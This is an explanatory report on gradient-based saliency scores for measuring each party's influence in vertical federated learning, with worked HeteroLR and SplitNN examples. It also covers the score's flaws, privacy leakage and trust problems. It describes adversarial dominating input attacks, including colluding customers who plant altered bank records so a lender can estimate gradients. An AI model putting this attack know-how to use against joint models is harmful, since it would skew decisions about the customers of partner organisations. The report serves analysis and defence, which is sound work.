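# Gradient-based saliency as a measure of each party's influence on a joint model's output

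## What is a joint model, and why measure each party's influence?

Gradient-based saliency measures how sharply a model's output responds to small changes in its input. It became widely known as a way to find the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. A few researchers have since applied it to joint models, which compute a single output from inputs supplied by two or more organisations, or parties. Each party gets one number, called its saliency score. Researchers have used this score to estimate what a party contributes to a prediction and to guide attacks on the model.

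The joint models in this report come from vertical federated learning (VFL). In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without sharing their raw data. In the vertical kind, they hold different features of the same people. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that decides on credit card applications. The bank knows each applicant's age and income, while a financial technology company knows the same person's deposits and how often they shop online. Privacy law and competition keep the two from pooling their data, but the bank may judge applicants better with all four features than with its own two.

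In horizontal federated learning, the parties hold the same features for different people, as when many phones each store their owner's typing. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) note in *ADI*, a study of attacks on vertical federated learning (VFL), that every participant in horizontal learning receives the full model and can predict without the others. Under VFL, each new prediction needs input from all the parties, so it makes sense to ask how much each one influenced a given output.

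Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) report in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* that very few VFL systems have reached real use. They also compared pairs of databases from Wikidata, a public store of structured facts, and found that only 0.2% of the pairs that might cooperate had fully matching records. In about two thirds of the pairs, one side had more than twice as many columns as the other. Banks and lenders can probably match records better than these figures suggest, since they can often identify a customer by phone number, but the imbalance in columns may well apply to them too. The examples below use two parties, the most common arrangement in practice.

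### One prediction through two designs

Suppose an online lender wants to score a customer who also has an account at a bank. Before any training, the lender and the bank must find the customers they share. In *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution* (Hardy, Henecka and colleagues, 2017), each side turns names, birth dates and similar identifiers into coded strings. A third party, the coordinator, compares the strings and tells each side how to reorder its rows so that they line up. After training, a prediction begins when one party sends out a customer's identifier and each side looks up its own features for that person.

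The simpler of the two standard designs is joint logistic regression, or HeteroLR. Each party multiplies each of its features by a weight fixed in training and adds up the results. Call the lender's sum a and the bank's sum b. The coordinator adds the two and applies the sigmoid function:

score = sigmoid(a + b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the lender can read the score as a probability, for instance that the customer will repay. If the lender's own records on a customer are neutral (a = 0), the score is 0.88 when the bank's records are favourable (b = +2) and 0.12 when they are unfavourable (b = −2).

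Hardy and colleagues protected the training of such a model with additively homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Their security argument assumes that participants are "honest-but-curious", meaning that each one follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. The encryption hides the bank's records from the lender but doesn't limit what the lender feeds in.

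The second design, the split neural network or SplitNN, replaces the weighted sums with neural networks. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, adapted it to institutions that hold different data on the same patients. A radiology centre runs its images through the first layers of a network, up to the "cut layer". A pathology centre does the same with its test results. Each sends on only the list of numbers that comes out, its embedding, and a server joins the two lists end to end and runs them through the remaining layers. For the lender and the bank, with x for a party's features and h for its embedding, the steps are:

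h(lender) = local model of the lender applied to x(lender)

h(bank) = local model of the bank applied to x(bank)

output = server model applied to [h(lender), h(bank)]

During training, the server calculates how the prediction error would change with each entry of the embeddings. It sends each party the results for its own embedding, which the party uses to adjust its local model.

Besides joining the lists end to end, *SplitNN-driven Vertical Partitioning* (Ceballos, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) tested merging them by taking the sum, average, product or maximum at each position. With the maximum, the server keeps only the largest entry at each position, so a party with a smaller entry has no effect there unless its entry becomes the largest. Splitting the network had little effect on accuracy in these tests. On two credit and marketing datasets, the version with the maximum scored 0.84 and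 0.81, against 0.83 and 0.80 for one network that saw all the data. On sentences from financial news, it scored 0.76 against 0.78.

The two designs differ in how one party's influence can depend on what the other sends. In HeteroLR, the bank adds the same b to the sum whatever the lender sends, and the parties interact only through the sigmoid. In SplitNN, the server model can give the bank's embedding great weight for some lender embeddings and almost none for others. SplitNN classifiers also commonly return one score per class, while two-class HeteroLR needs only one number.

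### Gradient, norm and variance

The derivative of an output with respect to one input is the rate at which the output moves when that input alone moves a little. With a = 0 and b = 2, raising b to 2.1 lifts the score from 0.881 to 0.891, or about 0.10 for each unit of b. The same step from b = 0 lifts the score from 0.500 to 0.525, or 0.25 for each unit. So the rate describes the model at one particular joint input, and the same bank can have a high rate for one customer and a low rate for the next. (An estimate made from a small step in this way is a finite difference.)

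A gradient is the list of such derivatives, one for each input. Suppose the bank computes b as 0.8 times income minus 0.5 times debt, both on a standard scale. Near b = 2, the score changes at a rate of about +0.08 per unit of income and −0.05 per unit of debt, so the gradient with respect to the bank's features is about (0.08, −0.05). One way to measure the gradient's overall size is its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, which is 0.13 here. A plain sum would give only 0.03 because the entries partly cancel, even though both features affect the score.

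Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Pang and colleagues use two kinds of variance that are easy to confuse. The class-score variance is calculated across the class scores in one customer's output and measures how uneven they are. Scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes have a variance of about 0.07, whereas three nearly equal scores have a variance close to zero. This variance is part of their saliency score for models with several classes. The variance over a party's inputs measures how much one output varies as that party's data change. If a stays at 0 and b is +2 for half of the customers and −2 for the other half, the resulting scores of 0.88 and 0.12 have a variance of about 0.145. Their definition of an input that dominates a joint model uses this second kind, calculated over the other parties' inputs.

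### From a map of pixels to one number per party

The saliency map goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which credits a similar technique to Baehrens and others (2010). The paper ranks the pixels of an image by their influence on the score for a class such as "dog". It starts with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The map shows the absolute value of each derivative at the pixel's position in the image. For colour images, it uses the largest value among each pixel's colour channels. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network,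 as in training.

They had some evidence that the maps carried real information. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, with a network trained only on image labels. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose method did not have that restriction. They also cautioned that a map might capture only the most distinctive part of an object, so parts of the dog could have low saliency. They used colour to extend the marked region to the rest of the object.

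Saliency maps extend easily from pixels to parties. The input to a joint model is the lender's features followed by the bank's, so a map over the whole input splits into two blocks, and the L1 norm of each block gives a single score for the party that owns those features. Pang and colleagues chose a single score partly for privacy, since it reveals much less about the bank's data than the full map would. They take a low score to mean that a modest change in the bank's input would hardly change the output, which is what a derivative measures. They then treat the bank's contribution as negligible, but this needs further argument because "contribution" and "influence" can refer to at least three different experiments.

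### Small change, replacement and removal

One experiment is to change the bank's input, b, slightly and measure how much the score changes. At a = 0 and b = 2, the score changes by about 0.10 per unit of b. This is the only one of the three effects that a gradient measures directly.

Another is to swap the bank's input for a different one. Replacing b = +2 with b = −2 takes the score from 0.88 to 0.12, a fall of 0.76. At the rate of 0.10 per unit, the predicted fall over those four units would be only about 0.4. The two calculations would agree in a purely linear model, where the rate is the same everywhere, and Simonyan and colleagues drew their intuition from that case. The result also depends on the replacement (a customer with b = 1.5 would still score 0.82), so a fair test has to average over many realistic ones. Image researchers used a similar test from the start. Zeiler and Fergus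 (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of a picture and recorded how the classifier's output changed. For joint models, the choice of test can change the result. When Pang and colleagues compared a party that held images with one that held questions about them, gradients and replacement gave clearly different shares.

The remaining experiment removes the bank altogether, and the result depends on what removal means. Setting b to 0 in the trained model gives a score of 0.5. Training a new model without the bank would give a different score, because the model would rely on the lender's features for some of the information that the bank's had provided, and a would probably no longer be 0.

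Ceballos and colleagues tested how losing parties affects a trained model's accuracy on the financial news sentences, with the features split among four parties and the parties dropping out at random. When the outputs were missing only at prediction time, accuracy under the maximum rule was 0.76 with one party gone (the same as with all four present), 0.70 with two gone and 0.63 with three. In a separate test, they trained the model with all four parties but left out the outputs of one, two or three of them at random in each round, so that no party was absent throughout. Accuracy was then 0.74, 0.72 and 0.69. They describe the losses as significant, which is fair with two or three parties gone. Losing any one party, however, could have almost no effect on accuracy because the others made up for the loss, so the result does not show that each of the four was useless. These figures are also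 averages over a whole test set and do not show which individual predictions changed.

### Why anyone asks

The most practical reason to measure influence is to decide who gets paid what. Luo and colleagues describe a pay-per-use arrangement in which the party that wants the predictions pays the others, possibly according to the importance of the features they provide. A bank that answers thousands of a lender's requests would want its fee to reflect how much its data contributed, and the lender would not want to pay for data that made no difference. How well saliency can divide such a fee is a separate problem, but the lender would naturally want to know how much worse the predictions would be if the bank were removed.

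Auditing is a second reason. *A Survey on Contribution Evaluation in Vertical Federated Learning* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists accountability, trust between the parties and the detection of free-riders, who benefit from a joint model but supply little of value. It also finds no consensus on the ultimate purpose of measuring contributions, which partly explains why the methods vary so much. Leave-one-out methods, one of the main families in the survey, compare results with and without a party, so they measure the effect of removing it. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank's records ever change a decision needs to know what would happen if those records were replaced with different ones, and a low rate of change in the model's output at one customer's data cannot settle that.

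The last reason is security. Each party to a joint model must accept an output that depends on data it cannot inspect, and a dishonest lender might look for an input that determines the result regardless of what the bank sends. A sudden fall in the bank's saliency score could be a sign of this attack, and the score takes little computation. But saliency measures the effect of small changes to an input, and the bank's real inputs differ far more than that from one customer to the next. A test for the attack therefore also has to replace the bank's input with those of many other customers and check whether the prediction changes.

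## How is a party's saliency score calculated?

Each saliency score belongs to one party and one joint input, for instance the bank and a single customer. Pang and colleagues first run the joint model on the lender's and the bank's data for that customer, which gives a list of class scores, the output. They then measure how fast the variance of this list changes as each of the bank's features changes, and add up the sizes of those rates:

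saliency(bank) = ‖ ∂Var(output) / ∂x(bank) ‖₁

The fraction is the gradient of the variance, and the bars with the subscript 1 stand for its L1 norm. When a two-class model returns only one score, such as the probability of repayment, the method uses the gradient of that score instead of the gradient of the variance.

If each bank feature can move up or down by at most 0.1, the largest change these moves can cause in the score is about 0.1 times the L1 norm of the gradient. In the earlier example, where the gradient is (0.08, −0.05), that change is about 0.013, reached when income rises and debt falls by 0.1 each.

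Each entry is a rate per unit, so it depends on the feature's units. If the bank recorded income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the entry for income would be a thousand times larger, although the model would make the same predictions. Parties therefore need to put their features on a common scale before anyone compares their scores. A party's score also depends on how many features it has, since each one adds a term. In the tests by Pang and colleagues, a party's input ranged from nine features of a vehicle to a table of 50 by 2,054 numbers describing an image.

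Two later attack papers reused the formula. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu and Jiang, 2025) applied it to each of the attacker's partners separately and specified that the output is a list of class probabilities. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Graph-based Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to parties that hold different parts of a network, such as papers linked by citations. It took the gradient with respect to the embeddings that the other parties send to the server, rather than the underlying data. All three papers use the score as a penalty in an attack. The attacker searches for an input that produces the label it wants while keeping the other parties' scores low.

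### Two variances with different meanings

Pang and colleagues call the input that such an attack produces an adversarial dominating input (ADI). Their formal definition fixes the lender's input and lets the bank's input vary over its whole distribution. The lender's input is an ADI if

variance over x(bank) of f(x(lender), x(bank)) ≤ ε

where f is the model's score for the attacker's label and ε is a small number. A variance near zero means that hardly any of the bank's records make a difference.

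The saliency formula also contains a variance, but Pang and colleagues do not state what it ranges over. It appears to be the variance of the class scores, because their algorithm runs the model on one lender input and one bank input, which produces no other numbers to take a variance over. Their special rule for two-class models also suggests this. The variance of a single class score is always zero, so without the rule every party in such a model would get a saliency score of zero. A variance over the bank's inputs would not need this rule. It would also make no sense in the formula, because averaging over all possible bank inputs leaves a value that depends only on the lender's input and has no derivative with respect to one customer's bank record.

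The two variances can move in opposite directions. In the earlier case, b is +2 for half of the customers and −2 for the other half. If the lender sends a = 4 for everyone, the joint scores are 0.998 and 0.881. Their variance over the bank's inputs is 0.003, down from 0.145 at a = 0, so the lender has removed most of the bank's effect. If the model returns the probabilities of both repayment and default, the class-score variance for a customer with b = +2 rises from 0.145 at a = 0 to 0.248 at a = 4, close to its maximum of 0.25. A lender that dominates the model thus lowers the variance in the definition and raises the one in the saliency formula. The formula can still give a low score, because it uses the rate at which the class-score variance changes, not its size.

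### What the score measures when a decision is close

None of the three papers works out what this rate measures, so the following calculation is an addition to them. Take a model that returns two probabilities, s for repayment and 1 − s for default. Their mean is 1/2, and each lies the same distance from it, so

Var(output) = (s − 1/2)²

(Some software divides by the number of entries minus one when it calculates a variance. That would double this value and every rate below, without changing the order of any two customers.) In joint logistic regression (HeteroLR), s is the sigmoid of a + b, and it changes at a rate of s(1 − s) per unit of b. By the chain rule, the variance changes at a rate of

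2(s − 1/2) · s(1 − s)

per unit of b. This is the plain derivative, s(1 − s), multiplied by 2s − 1, which is the gap between the two probabilities. The table compares the two rates for customers with different sums.

| a + b | Probability of repayment, s | Plain derivative, s(1 − s) | Derivative of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.058 |
| 1.32 | 0.79 | 0.167 | 0.096 |
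| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

The plain derivative is largest at s = 0.5, where the smallest change in the bank's records can turn a refusal into an approval. The derivative of the variance is zero there and peaks at s = 0.79 and, by symmetry, at 0.21. The two derivatives are nearly equal only for very confident predictions. Exact ties are rare, but the derivative of the variance is much smaller than the plain one for every close decision. At s = 0.55, the gap between the two probabilities is 0.1, so the derivative of the variance is a tenth of the plain one.

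The special rule for models with a single output therefore affects the scores as well as avoiding a technical problem. The same two-class model can be built to return either one probability or two, with identical predictions. For a customer at s = 0.5, the bank's rate per unit of b is 0.25, the highest possible, in the one-output version and zero in the two-output version. The order of customers can also change. The bank scores higher for the customer at 0.5 than for the one at 0.88 under the plain derivative, but lower under the variance.

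#### Raw scores

Many classifiers calculate a raw score for each class, then convert these scores into probabilities. Taking the variance of the raw scores instead of the probabilities gives very different results. For two raw scores that differ by a margin m, the variance is m²/4, and it changes at a rate of m/2 per unit of margin. This rate is again zero at a tie, but it grows without limit as the model becomes more confident.

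| Margin between the raw scores | Rate from raw scores | Rate from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.002 |

The confident prediction gets a rate 30 times that of the close one with raw scores, but only about a tenth of it with probabilities. Liu and Jiang avoid the ambiguity by defining the output as probabilities, while Pang and colleagues refer only to the "output" of the model. In their test on handwritten digits, the server model's last layer replaces negative numbers with zero, and its outputs are not probabilities unless a further step converts them. Pang and colleagues also describe the saliency score as a number between 0 and 1, but the formula sets no upper limit for either kind of output, because a party's weights can be any size. A score confined to that range must have been rescaled in a step that the formula does not include.

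#### A tie between two of many classes

With three or more classes, the score usually isn't zero at a tie, but it leaves out the part of a party's influence that would settle the tie. Suppose a lender sorts applications into "approve", "reject" and "refer to an adviser", and the model gives one applicant probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Let the bank have one feature, which raises the raw score for "approve" by 1 per unit and lowers the one for "reject" by the same amount. Let the lender's single feature raise the raw score for "refer" by 1 per unit. For probabilities p₁ to p_c calculated in the standard way (by the softmax function), the variance changes with the raw score of class j at a rate of

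(2/c) · p_j · (p_j − sum of all p²)

The sum of squares is 0.415 here. The rates for "approve" and "reject" are both about +0.01, but the bank's feature moves the two scores in opposite directions, so their contributions cancel and the bank's saliency score is exactly zero. The lender's saliency score is 0.021. Yet a tiny change in the bank's feature would break the tie between approval and rejection, while a tiny change in the lender's would not. The probability of approval changes by 0.45 per unit of the bank's feature and by only −0.045 per unit of the lender's.

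The cancellation follows from symmetry and does not depend on these particular numbers. The variance stays the same when two classes swap their scores, so when the two are tied, a small shift from "reject" to "approve" has the same effect on it as an equal shift the other way. The variance's rate of change in that direction is therefore zero at a tie. The same holds for raw scores.

How much this matters depends on the use. In the attacks, the search adds the saliency score to a second penalty, which is large whenever the model does not clearly favour the attacker's label. This steers the attacker away from ties, where the score would be low for reasons other than a lack of influence. An auditor measuring the bank's influence on ordinary customers has no such safeguard, and the bank's records are most likely to change the outcome for customers near the line between approval and refusal. For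 an audit, the derivative of a single class's score would be better. Simonyan and colleagues used it for their pixel maps, and the formal definition of an ADI also uses the score of one label. The derivative of the gap between the two leading classes is another option.

### Passing the derivative back to the party

In HeteroLR, the bank can calculate its saliency score alone, because it knows its own weights and receives s with every prediction. The gradient of s with respect to the bank's features is the list of its weights, each multiplied by s(1 − s). With the earlier weights of 0.8 for income and −0.5 for debt, the absolute weights add up to 1.3, so the score is 1.3 · s(1 − s), or 0.325 for a customer at s = 0.5.

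The lender's score is the same factor, s(1 − s), times the sum of its absolute weights. If that sum is 2.6, the lender scores twice as high as the bank for every customer, whatever either of them sends. Because this ratio is fixed when training ends, saliency scores in a two-class HeteroLR model can show that one customer's prediction is more sensitive than another's, but not that the balance between the parties has shifted.

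A split network (SplitNN) has no such fixed ratio, and no single party can calculate a score in it. The bank lacks the server model, and the server lacks the bank's data and local model, so they divide the work much as they do in training. Once the server has the embeddings, three steps remain:

1. The server computes the output and its class-score variance. It then works backwards through its own layers to find how fast the variance changes with each entry of the two embeddings.
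2. The server sends each party the rates for its own embedding.
3. Each party continues backwards through its local model to its features, takes the absolute values and adds them up.

The server differentiates the variance of the output rather than the prediction error, so it needs no true label, but it cannot reuse the gradients computed during training. One backward pass through the server model gives the gradients for all the parties.

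A small example shows what the bank does in the last step. Suppose its local model produces an embedding with two entries:

entry 1 = 0.8 · income − 0.5 · debt

entry 2 = 0.3 · income + 0.2 · debt

The server reports that the variance changes by 0.06 per unit of entry 1 and by −0.10 per unit of entry 2. One more unit of income raises entry 1 by 0.8 and entry 2 by 0.3, so the variance changes by 0.8 · 0.06 − 0.3 · 0.10 = 0.018. For debt, the change is −0.5 · 0.06 − 0.2 · 0.10 = −0.05. The bank's saliency score is the sum of the absolute values, 0.018 + 0.05 = 0.068. When the local model has many layers, the bank repeats the chain-rule calculation for each layer.

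The version in Liu and colleagues calculates the score at the embedding, which would give 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. This score depends on the embedding's scale. If the bank's local model produced entries half as large and the server model gave them twice the weight, every prediction would stay the same, but the embedding score would double to 0.32. The score at the bank's features would remain 0.068. The embedding score still has a practical advantage, because the server can calculate it without the bank's help.

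The line between raw data and embeddings isn't always clear. For small colour photographs, Pang and colleagues first ran each half of the picture through a standard image network and treated the resulting 10,752 numbers as the party's input. In another test, one party held questions in plain English. Words don't vary continuously, so the derivative has to be taken with respect to the numbers that represent them. A small change in those numbers usually produces something that doesn't represent any word. Pang and colleagues say this is why the gradient was a poor measure of the influence of the party with the questions.

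### Estimating the derivative from predictions alone

A lender that wants to attack the model cannot see the bank's local model and can hardly ask for its help. It can try to estimate the derivative from predictions. Pang and colleagues assume that a few customers collude with the lender. These customers show the lender their bank records. They also get a slightly altered copy of each record into the bank's database, either by changing their own details or by opening another account. Whenever a joint prediction concerns one of them, the lender recognises the customer's identifier. It collects the outputs for the original record and the altered copy and calculates a finite difference:

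gradient ≈ [Var(output at x(bank) + δ) − Var(output at x(bank))] / δ

Here δ is the small alteration. Pang and colleagues define it as a list with as many entries as the bank's input, so the formula divides a single number by a list. That isn't a standard operation, and its possible interpretations give different results.

#### One pair of predictions or many

Two predictions give only the change in the variance along the one direction in which the customer altered the record. With the same gradient of (0.08, −0.05) and a step of 0.01, if the customer raises both income and debt, the two effects partly cancel, and the change divided by the step is 0.03. If the customer raises income and lowers debt, the result is 0.13, which is the correct L1 norm. The lender could pick this direction only if it already knew the sign of each gradient entry.

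One way to read the printed formula is to divide the change by each entry of δ in turn. When both features rise by the same step, each gets an estimate of 0.03, and the L1 norm comes out at 0.06 instead of 0.13. This method can also overestimate the norm. If the bank's input were 392 pixels, half of an image, and each pixel had a true rate of 0.001, the true L1 norm would be 0.392. Moving all the pixels together and dividing by the step would assign 0.392 to each pixel, for a total of about 154.

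A full gradient requires a separate step for each feature. With d features, this takes d + 1 predictions, one for the original input and one for each altered input. The numbers below are for the party that the attacker targets in four of the datasets used by Pang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Numbers in the targeted party's input | Predictions for one full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Credit records | 10 | 11 |
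| Handwritten digits | 392 | 393 |
| Photographs with text tags | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Small colour photographs | 10,752 | 10,753 |

The difference affects how realistic the attack is. Pang and colleagues sampled 20 of the bank's inputs in their main tests. With one altered copy of each, the colluding customers would need to plant 20 extra records. Full gradients would require 200 with the credit data and 7,840 with the digits, which a bank would be more likely to notice. Pang and colleagues point out that the lender can prepare all the records in advance. It still needs new predictions each time it changes its own input, because the bank's gradient depends on what the lender sends.

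An analyst who needs only the overall size of a gradient, not its entries, can estimate it with less computation. The method is standard mathematics, although none of the three papers uses it. The analyst moves all the features at once by the same small step, choosing up or down at random for each, and squares the resulting rate of change. The average over many such moves approaches the sum of the squared entries. In the two-feature example, the possible rates are 0.03 and 0.13, and their squares average 0.0089, which equals 0.08² + 0.05². With 50 random moves, the typical error in the estimated sum is at most about 20%, regardless of the number of features. The square root of the sum is the L2 norm, a different measure of size from the L1 norm, so the results aren't interchangeable with L1 scores.

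#### Step size and noise

The step size is a compromise. A large step gives a poor estimate because the rate changes along the way. At a + b = 2, the true derivative of the repayment probability is 0.105 per unit of b. A step of 0.1 gives 0.101, but a step of 1 gives only 0.072. Stepping both up and down is more accurate. With steps of 1, half the difference between the two predictions is 0.111. This method takes 2d predictions for a full gradient.

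A very small step fails because dividing by it magnifies any error in the scores. Suppose the coordinator rounds all probabilities to two decimals, which can change the difference between two scores by up to 0.01. With a step of 0.01, the rounded score is 0.88 both before and after, so the estimated derivative is zero. With a step of 0.05, the rounded score goes from 0.88 to 0.89, and the estimate is 0.20, about twice the true value. Random noise in the output has a similar effect. If the coordinator returned only the winning label, finite differences would be useless, because a small step almost never changes the label.

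The data can also rule out small steps. Some features in the credit dataset, such as the number of late payments, take only whole-number values, so a step of 0.1 would produce impossible inputs. A larger step also partly corrects the flaw in the variance at a tie, where s = 0.5 and the exact derivative is zero. A finite difference of the two-class variance at that point gives 0.006 with a step of 0.1 and 0.053 with a step of 1, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of step.

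#### How much the estimate costs the attacker

Pang and colleagues ran their attack both with true gradients and with gradients estimated by finite differences. They counted an altered input as a success if it produced the attacker's label for at least 95% of the other party's test inputs. When the attacker could change its input without limits, using estimated gradients lowered the success rate from 65.1% to 45.2% on the photographs with text tags, from 92.9% to 78.8% on the digits, and from 99.8% to 99.0% on the credit data. This fits the expectation that estimates get worse as the number of features grows, but the datasets differ in other ways too.

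The attack didn't always do worse with estimates. On the tagged photographs, with limits on the changes and a stricter threshold of 99%, success rose from 22.0% to 32.8%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the estimated gradients may have been somewhat too large, which would speed up the search. Dividing by each entry of δ can make them too large, but so can other errors. An attack's success is a poor test of the score's accuracy, because a badly estimated score can still push the search in a useful direction, and the second penalty, for outputs that miss the attacker's label, also helps the attack succeed.

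The methods in the two later papers require no predictions from the real model. Liu and Jiang have the attacker train an imitation of the server model on other images and estimate the saliency score from the imitation. Liu and colleagues do the same with graphs. Both use a single alteration for each estimate, as in the 2022 formula, even though an attacker who has the imitation could calculate exact derivatives. With finite differences, the attacker can work out how to change its own input to lower the score without having to differentiate a derivative.

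Both papers also omit the L1 norm from the printed algorithm, although their definitions include it. This would matter if the code matched the algorithm. Without absolute values, the estimate can be negative, so a search for the lowest value would favour an input at which a small change in the bank's data sharply reduces the variance. The attacker instead needs an input at which such a change has little effect.

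### What a shared score reveals, and who must report it

Pang and colleagues also describe a cooperative use of the score, in which the parties test their own model for weaknesses. The lender tries many altered inputs, and the bank reports its saliency score for each. Pang and colleagues consider it "theoretically possible" that these reports leak private information, but they think the leak is low in practice because the bank reports one number instead of a whole saliency map. They do not measure the leak, and its size depends on the model's design.

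In a two-class HeteroLR model, the lender learns very little about customers from the bank's score. The lender already knows s, so it can divide the reported score by s(1 − s) to get 1.3, the sum of the bank's absolute weights. The bank might prefer to keep that sum private, but once the lender has it, the lender can predict every later score from s and learns nothing new from further reports.

The score from a split network depends on the bank's input in a more complicated way and can disclose more. Suppose that, for a given lender input, the bank's score is 0.07 for customers who have defaulted before and 0.12 for the rest. A lender that learned this pattern from a few colluding customers could tell from a single score whether any other customer had defaulted before. The risk also grows with the number of scores reported, so showing that one score is harmless does not show that many are.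 The test procedure allows up to 5,000 rounds with 20 altered inputs each, so the lender could in principle see how 100,000 of its own inputs affect the scores of a small set of bank records.

The detailed protocol reduces what the lender sees. The bank sends its scores to the coordinator, which divides the score after each alteration by the original score and passes only the ratio to the lender. However, the coordinator also receives the bank's embeddings, so this helps only if the bank trusts the coordinator more than the lender. Pang and colleagues also suggest secure aggregation, a set of cryptographic methods that reveal a total without the individual numbers. It requires at least three parties, because with two the lender could subtract its own score from the total to get the bank's. Even with three or more, an audit could miss changes in influence, because the total can stay level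 while one party's influence falls and another's rises.

The test procedure depends on honest reports, and Pang and colleagues state this as an assumption. They argue that normal participants have an incentive to cooperate, since they want to find weaknesses before an attacker does. If a higher score also earned a bank more money, the bank would have a reason to inflate it. In a split network, only the bank can carry out the last step of the calculation, because that step requires the bank's records and local model. In HeteroLR the lender can at least check that the reports are consistent, since the score divided by s(1 − s) has to be the same for every customer, but a bank that doubled all its scores from the start would still pass this check.

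The bank also has to trust the server. If the server doubled the rates it sent to the bank, an honest bank would report twice its true score. In the setting that Liu and Jiang describe, the party that holds the labels also runs the server model. If that party were the lender, it could raise or lower the bank's score and the bank could not tell. If the server instead calculated all scores from the embeddings, the bank would not need to report its score, but the server would still have to be trusted. This would also give the bank another way to raise its score, by shrinking its embeddings during training so that the server model learns larger weights to compensate.

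## When does a low saliency score show low influence?

A party's saliency score can be close to zero even though a different input from that party would reverse the outcome. Suppose the lender's records on a customer are so favourable that a = 6, and the bank sends b = +2. In joint logistic regression (HeteroLR), the customer's probability of repayment is 0.9997, and its derivative with respect to b is only 0.0003. With b = −10, the probability would be 0.018. Extrapolating from the derivative at b = +2 gives a fall of 0.004 over those twelve units, but the actual fall is 0.98.

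| b (with a = 6) | Probability of repayment | Derivative in b |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| −4 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| −6 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| −10 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The cause is saturation. The sigmoid cannot exceed 1, so once the sum is large, small changes in it barely move the output. A value of −10 can be realistic. For example, if the bank records whether a customer has committed fraud, and training gave that field a weight of −12, the field alone would take a customer from +2 to −10. A lender can also saturate the model on purpose by sending a very large value for a.

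*Null importance* (2026) shows the same effect in a trained network. It compared several ways of explaining a classifier of handwritten digits, using images that the network classified correctly and with very high predicted probabilities. The saliency maps for these images were close to zero. Because these were the network's most confident predictions, the result does not show how common the problem is among ordinary predictions.

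Differentiating the sum a + b instead of the probability partly fixes this. The rate is then 1 per unit of b for every customer, so the sigmoid no longer shrinks the bank's score. However, this exaggerates the bank's effect on the customer above, whose probability would fall by only 0.002 if b dropped from +2 to 0. It also doesn't correct for any saturation in the earlier layers of a split network (SplitNN).

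### What a low average proves

A low gradient can prove low influence if an analyst averages it over all of the bank's customers. Keep the lender's input fixed, and let f be the model's probability for one label. The Poincaré inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits how much f can vary:

variance over x(bank) of f ≤ C · mean over x(bank) of ‖∂f/∂x(bank)‖₂²

The left side is the variance that Pang and colleagues use to define an adversarial dominating input (ADI), and the right side contains the mean squared L2 norm of the gradient. The constant C depends on the distribution of the bank's inputs and is the same for every smooth model. Roughly, if the output changes slowly wherever there are customers, and no gaps separate the customers, the output cannot differ much between them.

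For a single, normally distributed input, C is the variance of that input. Suppose a = 6 and b has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so C = 1. The mean squared gradient is about 0.0000008, and the variance of the probability can be no larger. The actual variance is about 0.0000005. The bound means that at most about one customer in 12,000 can have a probability that differs from the average by 0.1 or more, so the low gradient does show that the bank has little influence while the lender sends a = 6.

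Even in this simple case, the limit needs the average over customers, because one typical customer's saliency score would make it too low. At b = 2, the squared derivative is only 0.0000001, about a seventh of the mean, because customers with lower b have much steeper gradients. An analyst could average the squared L1 scores instead of the squared L2 norms. The limit would still hold, because the L1 norm is never smaller than the L2 norm, but it would be looser.

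The guarantee covers the plain derivative of one label's probability, but when a model has three or more classes, it does not cover the class-score variance in the saliency formula. Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. As one of the bank's features rises, the probabilities shift gradually to 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, passing through 0.467, 0.467 and 0.067 halfway. Their squares add up to 0.44 at each of these points, and a suitable model can keep the sum at 0.44 throughout the shift. The class-score variance then never changes, so the bank's saliency score is exactly zero for every customer, even though the bank's data decide whether the first or the second class is most probable. Averaging over customers therefore cannot correct the formula's failure to detect influence at ties.

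### The link to Sobol indices

Engineers who simulate floods or power plants have long needed to know which of many uncertain inputs matter. A common measure is the total Sobol index. For the bank, it is the share of the output's variance that involves the bank's input, either alone or in combination with the lender's. Its numerator has a simple form:

½ · mean of [f(x(lender), x(bank)) − f(x(lender), x′(bank))]²

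Here x′(bank) is another bank record, drawn at random, so the index averages a replacement test over all customers. If the parties' inputs are independent, the numerator also equals the variance of the output over the bank's inputs, averaged over all the inputs the lender might send. Because this is an average, a lender can find one input that dominates the model even when the bank's total index is high.

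Estimating Sobol indices can take many runs of a model, so researchers looked for a substitute that needs fewer. A derivative-based global sensitivity measure is the mean squared derivative with respect to one input, taken over the whole input distribution. Sobol and Kucherenko proved that a constant times this measure is an upper bound on the total index when the inputs have uniform or normal distributions. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended the proof to a broad class of distributions with continuous densities. For each value of an input, they divide the share of cases below or above it, whichever is smaller, by the density at that value. Their constant is four times the square of the largest result.

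The limit was tested on a standard test function with 20 inputs, of which only the first ten have much influence. The results below are for four of the inputs.

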